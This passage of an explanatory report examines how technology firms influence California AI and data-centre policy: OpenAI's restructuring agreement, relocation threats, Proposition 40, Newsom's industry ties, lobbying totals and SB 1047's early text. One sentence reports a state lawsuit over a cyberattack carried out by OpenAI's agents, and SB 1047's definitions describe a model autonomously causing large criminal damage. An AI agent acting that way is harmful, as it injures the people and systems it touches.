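The commitment to stay is weak because it is subject to the directors' legal duties and to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission, and the agreement sets no penalty for leaving. The safety terms are more substantial and include a power to halt a release, whereas the Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch" law focused on transparency. Moving wouldn't cancel these terms, since ending the agreement takes both parties' consent and a San Francisco court hears any dispute.

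Critics doubted the nonprofit would be independent enough to use its powers. The agreement requires only one director besides the safety chair to serve solely on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI has a year to arrange that. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Johnson and Sumagaysay that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Bell's coalition of more than 60 nonprofits had wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent body. The coalition's precedent was Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. OpenAI's foundation instead received about 26% of the new company, worth $130 billion.

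OpenAI's economic importance to California came up in the negotiations. The agreement opens with the company's thousands of jobs, its tax payments and its economic impact of over a billion dollars a year, none of which bears on whether a charity has protected its assets. It is less clear whether this importance changed the terms. OpenAI made its largest known concession in May, well before the reports about leaving. Jennings also cleared the restructuring, though Delaware had far fewer OpenAI jobs to lose. Delaware is an imperfect comparison, because it earns a lot from incorporation fees and so has its own reasons to keep companies happy. Nobody outside the talks knows what Bonta would have demanded from a company that employed hardly anyone in California. The agreement didn't stop California from suing OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's agents.

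OpenAI also undercut any future threat to leave by signing the agreement, in which it attributes its growth "in large part" to being based in California, with access to the talent there.

### Who has actually moved

Some technology companies have moved their headquarters out of California, usually for reasons unrelated to AI law. In October 2021 Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders that the company would move its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin. He cited house prices, long commutes and a lack of room to grow, but also said Tesla would increase production at its Californian factory. In 2023 Tesla opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. When Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX would move its headquarters to Texas, he called a new Californian law on schools and gender identity the "final straw". That summer he also backed SB 1047, which other companies said would drive people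 out of the state.

Better data exist on rich individuals. In November 2012 California voters passed Proposition 30, which raised the top income tax rates by up to three percentage points, retroactively to the start of that year. Rauh and Shyu (2024), in *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners*, used the state's tax records to see who left. Among people earning over $5 million, 1.5% stopped filing as residents after the 2011 tax year, and 2.125% did so after the 2012 tax year. Across the whole top bracket, weighted by income, departures were 0.8 percentage points above normal, which Rauh and Shyu equate to 535 extra departures among 66,936 taxpayers.

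Most of the lost revenue came from people who stayed in California but reported less income. Departures and lower reported income together eliminated 45.2% of the expected extra revenue in the first year and 60.9% within two years. Departures accounted for only 9.5% of that loss, so by this estimate migration cost the state roughly 4% to 6% of what the tax increase would otherwise have raised.

Other researchers find even less movement. Rauh and Shyu acknowledge that Varner, Young and Prohofsky (2018) used the same Californian tax records and found negligible effects on migration in either direction. Young and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion about millionaires nationwide. On either view, nearly all high earners stayed. Star scientists, a group closer to AI researchers, may be more mobile. Rauh and Shyu cite Moretti and Wilson (2017), who found that these scientists' moves between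 states responded strongly to both personal and corporate taxes.

These studies all measure reactions to taxes, which people can escape by moving. The results probably overstate how many people would leave over an AI safety law, because such a law doesn't directly cost engineers money. It could still affect where engineers work if it led their employers to hire elsewhere, but the tax studies can't measure that effect.

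SB 53 offers a more direct test, though a mild one. It took effect in January 2026, and technology companies' stock pay supplied a growing share of the state's income tax that year. Newsom's count of leading AI companies in California was the same in September 2026 as in 2024, which suggests no exodus, although his office may have reused an old number. A law with heavier duties or more legal liability might have a different effect.

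### Proposition 40, the billionaire tax

Moving did offer billionaires a way to avoid the tax in Proposition 40, which Californians voted on in November 2026. The measure proposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, payable in 2027. Health care would have received 90% of the money. The sponsor, the health workers' union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, wanted to replace federal funding that the state was losing.

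Voters rejected the billionaire tax, Proposition 40. The uncertified count on 9 November was 52.9% no to 47.1% yes, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). The main opposing committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million, including over $100 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Some of this money supported two rival measures designed to block the tax. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), and the union plans to try again in 2028.

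Newsom opposed the tax and warned that it would drive the state's richest residents away. He favours a federal minimum tax on the very wealthy, which they couldn't avoid by moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Ro Khanna, who represents much of Silicon Valley in Congress, campaigned for the state tax.

Brin and his co-founder Larry Page began cutting ties with California before the residency date, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg instead committed to stay for eight years unless something unforeseen happened. In return, Meta agreed to give him non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company.

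Economists disagreed about whether the state would come out ahead:

| Source | One-time revenue | Effect on income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters | About $100 billion | Billionaires pay about $3.2 billion a year in total |
| Legislative Analyst's Office | Tens of billions, over several years | Possible loss of under $1 billion a year |
| Hoover Institution paper | About $30 billion | Losses large enough to leave the state $38.9 billion worse off overall |

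The dispute is mostly about how many billionaires would leave and how much income tax California would lose as a result. The Hoover figures, as Newsweek reports them, imply a loss of about $69 billion. If billionaires pay $3.2 billion a year in income tax, that is more than 21 years of payments from all of them combined. The Hoover estimate therefore holds only if many billionaires leave for a long time, if each pays much more income tax than the drafters' side assumes, or some of both. The Legislative Analyst's Office is much closer to the drafters on this point, though it was less definite about how much the tax on billionaires would raise.

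Even on the pessimistic view, a founder's move would affect California's budget far less than a company's, because Brin, for example, can move without taking Google's engineers with him. All the state's billionaires together pay less than a quarter as much tax as ten technology companies withhold on employees' stock pay, which is roughly $14 billion a year.

Proposition 40 concerned billionaires in every industry and opponents had many reasons to vote no, so the result can't show what Californians think about AI regulation. Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association, for example, objected partly to how the money would be divided. Baig (2026) argued in *Prop. 40's failure points to the tax California already pays* that the opposition won by stoking economic fears and confusing voters. If that's right, warnings about departures can sway the public as well as officials. But a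 poll in October had found 45% support, close to the final yes vote, so the campaign may mainly have won over undecided voters.

The spending against Proposition 40 is also a poor guide to what founders would pay to defeat an AI bill. Someone worth $200 billion would have owed $10 billion under the measure, so $100 million spent against it was 1% of what they stood to owe. No AI safety law California has passed so far costs a founder anything close to $10 billion.

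Newsom's position is more informative. In the same autumn that he warned about billionaires leaving, he signed new AI auditing laws and ordered stricter safety rules. This is consistent with him taking threats to leave seriously only when people can avoid a charge by moving. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI supported two of the auditing bills, so he had less reason to fear that signing them would drive it away.

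## The governor's relations with technology companies

Some of the billionaires Newsom feared losing are old acquaintances. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reports that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Newsom also has donors in the industry, asks companies to give to charity and has signed partnerships with several of them.

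### Friends and donors from San Francisco

Newsom has held public office since 1997, first in San Francisco as a city supervisor and then mayor. He also owned a wine shop there, where the city made him install a mop sink even though the floor was carpeted. His irritation at the rule helped draw him to government. In his 2013 book *Citizenville*, he complained that governments were slow to adopt technology. He recalled wanting to impress the president of Estonia with San Francisco's plan to let people pay parking meters by phone, but learning that Estonians had been doing so for years.

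When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, more than half a dozen technology executives and investors gave over $100,000 each to his campaign against it. They included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the investor Ron Conway. California doesn't limit donations to an official's campaign against a recall. A successful recall would probably have put a Republican in office, so Democratic donors had reasons to help Newsom that were unrelated to technology law.

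Newsom has also fallen out with parts of the industry. After the trade association NetChoice sued to block a 2022 law on children's online privacy, he complained to technology executives directly. His relationship with Elon Musk soured as Musk moved to the right and threatened to take his companies out of the state. In 2024 Musk posted a video that faked Kamala Harris's voice, and Newsom promised to outlaw such manipulation in advertisements. He then joined Benioff on stage at Salesforce's conference and signed several bills there against deceptive altered content.

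### Former aides and advisers

Former aides can be valuable to a company because they know how the governor makes decisions and whom he trusts. State law bars them from paid lobbying of his administration for a year, but they can advise an employer on strategy immediately. People who only give advice generally don't have to register as lobbyists, so much of this influence doesn't appear in lobbying records. Even a full list of former aides in the industry wouldn't show what they had achieved.

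When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also announced a group of experts to recommend safeguards for AI. Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*, a critical account by an advocacy group, objected that one of the experts, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, had opposed the bill and founded an AI start-up. The experts published their report in June 2025, and the State of California credits their recommendations as the basis for SB 53. Li's stake in the industry therefore didn't stop the group from supporting regulation, though a different group might have recommended a stricter law.

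### Behested payments

A behested payment is a donation to a charity or public cause made at an elected official's request. These payments have no upper limit, but once those from one source reach $5,000 in a year, the official must report them within 30 days.

The payments peaked during the pandemic. Companies including Facebook, Google and the insurer Blue Shield gave $226 million to government causes on Newsom's behalf in 2020, according to Gutierrez and Moore (2021), in *Facebook, Google, Other Corporate Giants Flooded Newsom With Record $226 Million*.

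Recent sums are much smaller. Meta made 34 behested payments in 2025, worth a total of $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators from both parties, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). CalMatters does not say how much of this Newsom requested. The total was about 4% of the nearly $30 million that Meta spent on influencing California politics that year.

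Newsom's spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, told CalMatters that the payments are "transparent and public" and have no effect on what Newsom or the state decides. The money goes to charities, not to Newsom, but a company can still earn goodwill by funding a cause he cares about. The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's political ethics regulator, describes behested donations in its *Stipulation, Decision, and Order* (2026) as a way donors may seek favour with officials.

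The same document weakens the claim of transparency, because it shows that Newsom reported 36 payments late, worth $5,534,253 in total. All but two went to the California Fire Foundation after the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. Apple, Amazon, PayPal, DoorDash and Uber gave $1.27 million of the total, while Meta and Google weren't among the donors. Newsom filed the wildfire reports on 5 September 2025, between four and seven months late, so these payments were missing from state filings for most of that year's legislative session.

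Newsom and the commission's enforcement staff agreed on a proposed penalty of $31,500. In November 2024 the commission had approved a $10,500 penalty against him in a similar case about 18 late reports, covering $14.4 million of payments. In his favour, he filed all 36 of the later reports before investigators contacted him, and they found no evidence that he meant to conceal anything. His office had also filed hundreds of other reports on time.

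A behested payment is weak evidence of influence by itself. Google made only one in 2025, giving $10,000 to a nonprofit in June at the request of Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53. Wiener was then trying to impose new duties on Google and other developers of frontier models, and he succeeded three months later. The payment was tiny for Google and could have helped it get a hearing on the bill's details, but it didn't persuade Wiener to drop the bill. Critics who see Meta's payments as proof of influence over Newsom would have to explain why Google's had so little effect on Wiener.

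### Partnerships with the state

In August 2024 Newsom and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed an agreement on AI training and research. Pluribus News' *California partners with NVIDIA to train workforce for AI future* describes it as non-binding. A year later Newsom announced agreements with Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft.

| Company | What the company offered | What the state offered |
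|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Courses, certificates, technical guidance, help with access to hardware and software | Funding for AI training, and to explore support for start-ups |
| Google | Free courses for students, teachers and state workers; training for start-ups | To help public agencies use Google's AI infrastructure |
| Adobe | AI software for schools and colleges, free teacher training | To explore ways to speed up the software's adoption statewide |
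| IBM | Teaching material, faculty training, access to its software | To help find funding for AI laboratories |
| Microsoft | Faculty training in AI, cybersecurity and its Copilot assistant | To consult local colleges about the training |

Under the 2025 agreements that Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft signed, the parties exchange no money and each pays its own costs. The agreements are non-binding and last three years, and any party can leave with 30 days' notice. They also state that no party's commitments depend on what another does in return, and they don't mention legislation.

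*Governor Newsom partners with world's leading tech companies* (Governor of California, 2025) announced the deals as free for the state and for schools, but they may lead to later sales. Adobe's text offers its software "subject to any applicable fees", and Google's allows for the possibility that the state will buy licences for its employees under the normal procurement rules. *California, NVIDIA launch first-of-its-kind AI collaboration* (Governor of California, 2024) said that California would fund AI training for workers, but did not say that Nvidia would receive any of the money.

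The companies could gain future customers even from free products. Google later offered training and AI tools, including Gemini for Education, to more than 2 million community college students and faculty, according to California Community Colleges (2025). Students who learn on Gemini may well keep using it at work. The colleges got tools and training they might otherwise have had to buy.

The timing of the agreements doesn't suggest a trade for weaker regulation. Although Newsom vetoed SB 1047 seven weeks after signing an agreement with Nvidia, he signed SB 53, which regulates Google, about seven weeks after announcing the agreement with Google.

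Other dealings have involved public money. During the pandemic, at least 30 technology and health companies received no-bid state contracts or helped to fund and carry out public health work, according to KFF Health News' *Salesforce, Google, Facebook. How Big Tech Undermines California's Public Health System*. A 2024 deal between Google, newspaper publishers and the state led legislators to shelve a bill that would have made Google and Meta pay news outlets for distributing their content. The deal was expected to provide $250 million over five years for journalism and AI research, some of it from taxpayers. The Los Angeles Times reported that this was a fraction of what the companies might have owed under the bill. Publishers supported the deal, but journalists' unions had no part in the negotiations and opposed it. The deal is much stronger evidence of influence than the training agreements,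 because Google got rid of a bill it had lobbied against and Newsom committed public money to the alternative.

Newsom's administration promotes the industry while regulating it. In March 2026, he ordered new safeguards for state AI contracts. Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), which announced the order, also reported that the Bay Area had attracted 51% of the US funding for AI start-ups recorded on one investment platform. The order also helps Californian companies in disputes with Washington. If the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic, California will now decide for itself whether to do business with that company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules*.

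### How these ties could affect a decision

Friends and donors may find it easier to get the governor's attention. In September 2024, while deciding whether to sign SB 1047, Newsom went to Salesforce's conference and listened backstage as two leaders in AI argued for and against the bill. Days before he vetoed it, he said that the decision on such a bill "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been half joking, and the bill's supporters evidently had access to him too. But it's reasonable to think that a governor who spends time at technology conferences hears the industry's side more often.

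Newsom's ties to technology companies might also make him more willing to trust what they tell him about a bill's costs or necessity. In 2024 he vetoed AB 3048, which would have made web browsers offer a single setting for refusing the sale of personal data. He wrote that most browsers already had such an option or allowed users to add one. Consumer Watchdog replied that Chrome, Safari and Edge, which together had nearly 90% of the market, had no such option, and that Safari didn't allow users to add one either. If that's right, Newsom vetoed the bill partly because of a factual mistake, but there is no public evidence that he got it from a company.

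Newsom shares the technology companies' belief in innovation and has written a book about it. The effect of this belief on his decisions is hard to separate from the effect of lobbying, because if he already agrees with the companies, he might veto a bill without being lobbied. But he formed his views in San Francisco, among some of the people who now want his help, so they may have influenced him even if his views are sincere.

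A politician's hope of future support leaves the least evidence of any influence, since donations become public only after someone makes them. Newsom may run for president, which gives him a reason to want technology companies' support, but also a reason to please unions and parents.

### His record on AI bills

Newsom's defenders say that he has signed more AI laws than any other governor and that his doubts about broad rules long predate the current lobbying. Dee Dee Myers, who directs his economic development office, told the Los Angeles Times that nobody elsewhere would accuse California of failing to regulate: "That's not our brand." Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress denied that Newsom was too close to technology companies and said they had often wished he had decided differently. (O'Boyle's group has some interest in saying so.)

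Newsom has signed many AI bills. His office publicized 17 that he signed in 2024. For 2025, MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) counted 48 AI bills that the Legislature considered. On those figures, 37 bills never reached him, so most of the bills that failed that year failed before he had to decide on them. In September 2026 he signed 13 bills on children's use of social media and AI at one ceremony, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026).

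The table separates laws that mainly require disclosure from those that restrict what companies do or make them liable for harm, because a simple count would give a labeling requirement for political advertisements the same weight as a ban on a product feature. The table also includes some privacy and social media bills because they affect the same companies.

| Year | Disclosure laws signed | Restrictions and liability signed | Main vetoes |
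|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI training data; AI in political advertisements | Limits on addictive feeds for minors | SB 1047; browser privacy; children's data; human drivers in autonomous trucks; autonomous vehicle crash data |
| 2025 | SB 53 | Companion chatbot safeguards; no legal defence that an AI acted autonomously | AB 1064; SB 7 |
| 2026 | Layoffs caused by AI | Ban on addictive features for under-16s; liability for failing to protect children; human review of firings | Two union-backed bills on AI in health care |

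Some laws don't fit neatly into one column. SB 53, for example, also protects whistleblowers and allows civil penalties.

The critics' strongest evidence comes from 2024. According to Consumer Watchdog, TechNet opposed all five vetoed bills in the table. But Consumer Watchdog picked those five to make its case and left out SB 976, the law on addictive feeds. Newsom signed that law despite opposition from NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta and Google. He also vetoed bills on autonomous trucks in both 2023 and 2024, which supports his claim to have held these views for some time.

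By 2026 the governor was signing much stricter laws. The ban on features such as infinite scroll for under-16s restricts how social media companies keep young users on their services. Meta made far more behested payments than Google in 2025 and still faced the new restrictions, so the payments evidently didn't buy general protection from regulation.

Newsom has been more cautious about the most capable AI models. The 2026 law on independent verification organisations lets reviewers recommend ways to reduce the risks they find. In September 2026, he issued an executive order telling the Government Operations Agency to speed up the new oversight laws, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances `Kill Switch'* (2026). The order also revived SB 1047's emergency "kill switch", but as a plan for officials to develop.

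Ties to Google and Meta can't easily explain this difference, because both companies run social media services and develop AI models. Public concern about children probably explains more of it. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, may also help explain it. He made a similar complaint about breadth when he vetoed AB 1064, a bill to protect children.

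## How companies lobby on a bill in Sacramento

Companies have usually been working on a bill for months by the time it reaches the governor. State law requires them to report their total lobbying spending each quarter, but not how much they spent on each bill, according to *The Data Center Backlash Is Here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026). Letters, committee analyses and successive versions of the bill often reveal more than the totals do.

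### Letters and amendments

Opponents typically begin with a letter to the first policy committee. AB 1577 would make data centres report their energy use. On 25 March 2026, two weeks before a hearing on the bill, opponents set out their objections in *AB 1577 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). They supported the state's goals but called monthly reporting burdensome and impractical, and warned that the detailed data could put critical infrastructure at risk. By late June the bill still required reporting but limited what officials could disclose, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 1577* (2026).

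The opponents therefore got something close to one of their requests. This is only moderate evidence of influence, because the April version of the bill already provided for publishing the figures in anonymised and combined form (Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy, *AB 1577*, 2026). The bill's author may have tightened the secrecy rules without much prompting.

Companies also point out drafting problems, some of them real. SB 886, a 2026 bill on what data centres pay for electricity, exempted publicly funded research facilities and some other sites. Private universities worried that the exemption left them out, and internet and cable companies worried that it didn't cover the data centres behind their services. The Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *SB 886* (2026), a staff analysis, took both concerns seriously and suggested that the bill's author revise the list of exemptions.

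### Trade associations

The same analysis lists 11 registered opponents of SB 886. Ten are business associations, including TechNet, the Data Center Coalition and the California Chamber of Commerce. The only individual company is the utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E).

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft didn't report lobbying directly on data centres in that session, but Google, OpenAI and Microsoft belong to the Data Center Coalition, which opposed nearly every bill on the subject. Matthew Freedman of The Utility Reform Network, a ratepayers' group, told Ortiz and Johnson that such associations "serve as a mouthpiece for the tech industry". An association lets its members fight a popular bill without putting their own names on the opposition list. It also hides disagreement among them, so its position is weak evidence of what any one member wants.

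Senator Steve Padilla, the author of SB 886, said that Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic had promised at the White House to pay the cost of connecting their data centres to the grid, and that his bill would turn those promises into law. Microsoft's trade association opposed the bill, though a company could sincerely accept the cost and still object to other parts of the bill. Anthropic paid a lobbyist to work on data centre policy in 2026, but a spokesperson said the company neither supported nor opposed any specific bill.

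### Costs, advertising and the governor's office

A bill's opponents can also argue that it would be expensive for the state to administer. The utilities commission estimated that SB 886 would cost it between $750,000 and $2 million at first and then $500,000 to $1.2 million a year, far above the threshold for the suspense file. Such estimates can be high without any lobbying, because designing electricity rates takes staff, but they put a bill at risk. In May 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee held SB 978, another bill on data centre rates, according to LegiScan's *CA SB978* (2026), while SB 886 went ahead. Lobbying could explain the difference, but so could a wish to avoid passing two similar bills.

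Companies with enough money can advertise their position to voters, often through an association. Google did this on a large scale in 2024.

Lobbyists can approach the governor's staff while a bill's text is still changing, well before he has to sign or veto it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that legislators announced a compromise on SB 886 and a companion bill on 28 August 2026, with Newsom's participation. The session ended three days later, so the compromise came about as late as the 72-hour rule allows. A governor who takes part in such talks can get a bill changed without writing a veto message. The public learns little about these talks. Google's report for the third quarter of 2024, for instance, listed the governor's office among those the company had lobbied but didn't break down the spending.

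### What companies spend

AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million on influencing California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters. This covers lobbying, campaign contributions and behested payments. Most of it was campaign money, since Meta alone gave more than $25 million to 44 political committees. (By October 2026, technology interests had supplied at least a fifth of contributions to outside groups in legislative races, as CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) found.)

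Oil and gas companies spent about the same in total in 2025, but almost $34 million went to lobbying and $5.3 million to campaigns. The table shows only lobbying.

| Spender | Lobbying in 2025 | Another period |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least $4.6 million, its record | Nearly $366,000 in July–September 2024 |
| Google | More than $3.5 million | $10.7 million in July–September 2024 |
| Amazon | More than $1.7 million | More than $500,000 in the first half of 2026 |
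| Anthropic | More than $200,000 | Nearly $90,000 in the first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | More than $155,000 | Nearly $140,000 in 2024 |
| Oil and gas companies | Almost $34 million | More than $17 million in the first half of 2026 |

The five technology companies together spent around $10 million on lobbying in 2025, less than a third of the oil and gas figure. *The fossil fuel industry is spending record amounts* (Winters, 2026) reports the 2026 figure for oil and gas, which comes from an environmental coalition's analysis. That figure includes $10.3 million in the first quarter, a record for the industry.

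Technology companies are also a small part of all lobbying in the state. Companies, unions and advocacy groups spent a record $545 million in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025). The energy industry spent the most, followed by technology. The $10.7 million that Google spent in one quarter was about 2% of the 2024 total. Payments to lobbying firms reached $93.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, 12% more than in the first, according to Capitol Weekly's *Special interests spent nearly $530 million on lobbying firms this cycle*. That figure excludes the wages of companies' own lobbyists.

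### AB 886 and the agreement with Google

Google's record quarterly lobbying spending went mostly to fighting AB 886, which would have made large platforms either pay a fee or negotiate payments with Californian news outlets for using their work. The bill ended in a deal between Google and the state. It could have cost Google tens of millions of dollars a year or more, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). A second bill, by state senator Steve Glazer, would have charged the platforms a fee and, by his estimate, raised $500 million a year for news outlets.

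Of the $10.7 million that Google spent on lobbying that quarter, the California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million and the Computer and Communications Industry Association received $7 million, according to LAist. Both groups ran advertisements against the two journalism bills. The rest of Google's spending was a little under $1 million, close to Amazon's $918,000.

Google's ordinary lobbying may well have grown in 2025, even though its total lobbying spending fell from over $10 million in 2024 to $3.5 million. Without the payments to the two associations, it spent only about $1.5 million in the first nine months of 2024. The 2024 total also doesn't measure what Google spent against AI safety rules. Google opposed SB 1047 that year, but the bill's author, Scott Wiener, said that its lobbying on the bill inside the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity".

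In August 2024 Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, the author of AB 886, announced the agreement that replaced it. Google would put $55 million in new money over five years, or $11 million a year, into a fund for local newsrooms, and $70 million into an AI accelerator. It would also continue $10 million a year in existing grants, which it had threatened to withdraw if the bill passed. The state would put $70 million of taxpayers' money into the newsroom fund, more than Google.

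All of these sums were pledges, and the state's share also depends on the annual budget, so newsrooms may not have received the announced total.

Glazer called the agreement "an escape clause for Google" and thought the company had spent heavily to get a cheaper alternative to the bills. Wicks had said the deal was the best possible. They could both be right. The advertising named the bills, ran during the talks, and preceded an outcome that suited Google, which makes this one of the better-documented cases of instrumental power in Sacramento. It's less clear that the advertising produced the outcome, because Google could also threaten to withdraw its grants, and Meta had threatened to remove news from Facebook and Instagram.

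On one day two weeks after the session ended, Google gave $107,500 to the lieutenant governor and 39 legislators, including Wicks. The donations came too late to buy votes on the bill, though legislators might have expected them. The money could also help Google with the next bill.

### Data centres in 2025

The four data centre bills of 2025 mostly failed. Padilla's SB 57 began as a plan to give data centres a separate electricity rate, so that households wouldn't pay for grid upgrades needed by data centres. Early drafts also required them to install large batteries. In late August the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the separate rate and made a compulsory study of costs optional, as CalMatters' *California lawmakers wanted to get tough on data centers* reported. PG&E then dropped its opposition, but the Data Center Coalition did not.

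Senator Padilla's office attributes the changes to "intense pressure from data center developers". This is better evidence than timing alone, though Padilla has some reason to blame others for a weak law. The amendment also saved the state money, which is the committee's official concern. In the same month, PG&E adopted a rule making large new customers pay the initial cost of transmission lines, so regulators were already dealing with part of the problem.

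The associations said that the water reports required by AB 93 could reveal trade secrets. An amendment directed the reports to water suppliers instead of government officials, which made them harder for the public to obtain, but Newsom still vetoed the bill. Amendments to AB 222, on energy use, had removed the words "efficiency standards" from its title by July, as the marked-up text in the California Legislature's *AB 222* (2025) shows. That bill died on the suspense file. Padilla postponed a fourth bill, on incentives for clean power.

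The industry's main argument was that data centres would go elsewhere. Ahmad Thomas, who runs the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, cited a $40 billion Google project in Texas. California could lose property tax and construction jobs if they did, but it has more at stake in the income tax on engineers' pay. Shaolei Ren, an AI researcher at UC Riverside, said in CalMatters' *Big Tech blocks California data center rules, leaving only a study requirement* that where companies build data centres has little to do with where AI researchers live.

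### Data centres in 2026

A year later Newsom signed seven data centre bills on one day, 21 September. They covered the same four subjects.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for electricity costs | SB 57: separate rate, reduced to an optional study | SB 886 and AB 2383: special rates and terms; SB 1168: study of further rate changes |
| Water use | AB 93: veto | AB 2469: disclosure before local approval; AB 2619: reports on sources and consumption |
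| Energy use | AB 222: died on the suspense file | AB 1577: reports to the state and local agencies |
| Environmental standards | Clean power incentives: postponed | SB 887: environmental review, faster for projects that meet set standards |

SB 1168 requires the utilities commission only to "assess opportunities" for new rates, according to the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1168*. This makes the law weaker than some news reports suggested.

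The industry was at least as important to California's economy as in 2025, but public opinion had changed. *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a July poll in which nearly three-quarters of Californians opposed an AI data centre in their community. Some cities were already banning such centres. Assemblymember Diane Papan, who wrote both the vetoed water bill and its successors, said legislators were "in a totally different environment". This fits Culpepper's prediction that business loses influence once a technical subject becomes a public quarrel, and is hard to reconcile with a strong version of structural power, which would predict a repeat of the 2025 veto.

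The companies still got better terms. The June version of SB 886 would have required each data centre to pay in advance for at least 15 years of new zero-carbon power, enough for half of its hourly needs. It would also have required data centres to join a demand response programme, cutting their electricity use when the grid is short of power. GovBuddy's *SB 886* (2026), the signed text, has no clean power requirement and makes demand response optional. The commission's deadline also moved from July 2027 to January 2028.

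Committee staff recommended removing the clean power requirement because the state had already ordered utilities to buy more supply, and buying too much could raise everyone's bills. They proposed that data centres pay for whatever power was needed to serve them, and Padilla's office says the final package with AB 2383 makes them cover those costs. The amendment therefore addressed a risk to households, though environmental groups lost a requirement they wanted.

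Committee staff had recommended keeping compulsory demand response. The Data Center Coalition and its allies had objected to it in March, arguing that it might interrupt computing for hospitals and government services. The requirement was still in the bill in August, when St. John (2026) described it in *Major data center bills advance in California despite industry pushback*, but it became optional by the end of the month, after Newsom joined the talks. The final text matches a specific request that staff had not supported. This is probably the best evidence of industry influence on the 2026 package, although nobody has published a record of who asked for the change at the end.

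Other amendments corrected faults in the bill. The June draft let data centres recover part of their grid connection payments from a utility's "net revenues", but did not specify which revenues. The signed law limits a data centre's refunds to 75% of the transmission revenue that the utility receives from it. The draft also put several kinds of electricity service under a single tariff (a set of prices and conditions), although existing rules treated them separately. PG&E complained that the bill conflicted with existing regulatory processes, and committee staff agreed that this structure was confusing. The final package separated the services.

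### Why spending totals don't measure influence

The Data Center Coalition had two of its three highest quarters of lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, then lost on all seven bills. It probably spent more because it expected to lose. The campaign consultant Jim Ross told CalMatters that when companies face regulation, "that is when they're going to engage."

Comparing how often bills pass with and without lobbying against them is misleading if companies lobby hardest against the bills most likely to pass. Suppose a company opposes 20 bills. It ignores ten that each have a 5% chance of passing and lobbies against ten that each have an 80% chance, reducing their chances to 60%. On average, six of the bills it lobbied against will pass, compared with 0.5 of those it ignored. This might suggest that lobbying backfires, even though it stopped an average of two bills.

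The totals can also exaggerate a company's interest in a bill. PG&E spent $2.86 million on lobbying between April and June 2026, more than in any quarter since 1999 except one in 2018, and news coverage ranked it as the top spender on data centres. The company said that less than 5% of this, or at most about $143,000, concerned data centres. Google's 2024 total likewise exaggerates its interest in AI safety.

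Low spending is equally hard to interpret. The $155,000 OpenAI spent in 2025 wouldn't pay for much advertising, but the company could call the attorney general directly that year, and officials already knew how many people it employed.

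## SB 1047: the frontier AI bill amended and vetoed in 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 to stop the most capable AI models from causing a catastrophe. Companies' influence is easier to trace on this bill than on most, because Anthropic sent the Legislature an itemised list of the changes it wanted about three weeks before a committee amended the text. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the amended bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

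### What the first version required

The first version, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and any other model likely to perform about as well. It set no minimum cost. Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, estimated that a model of this size would cost at least $100 million and said that no public one yet existed, according to a committee analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). A later definition, described in a California State Assembly analysis, covered a newly trained model only if the computing for it cost more than $100 million.

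The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

A model had a "hazardous capability" if it would make one of these harms significantly easier to cause, even if the danger appeared only after outside experts had modified the model.

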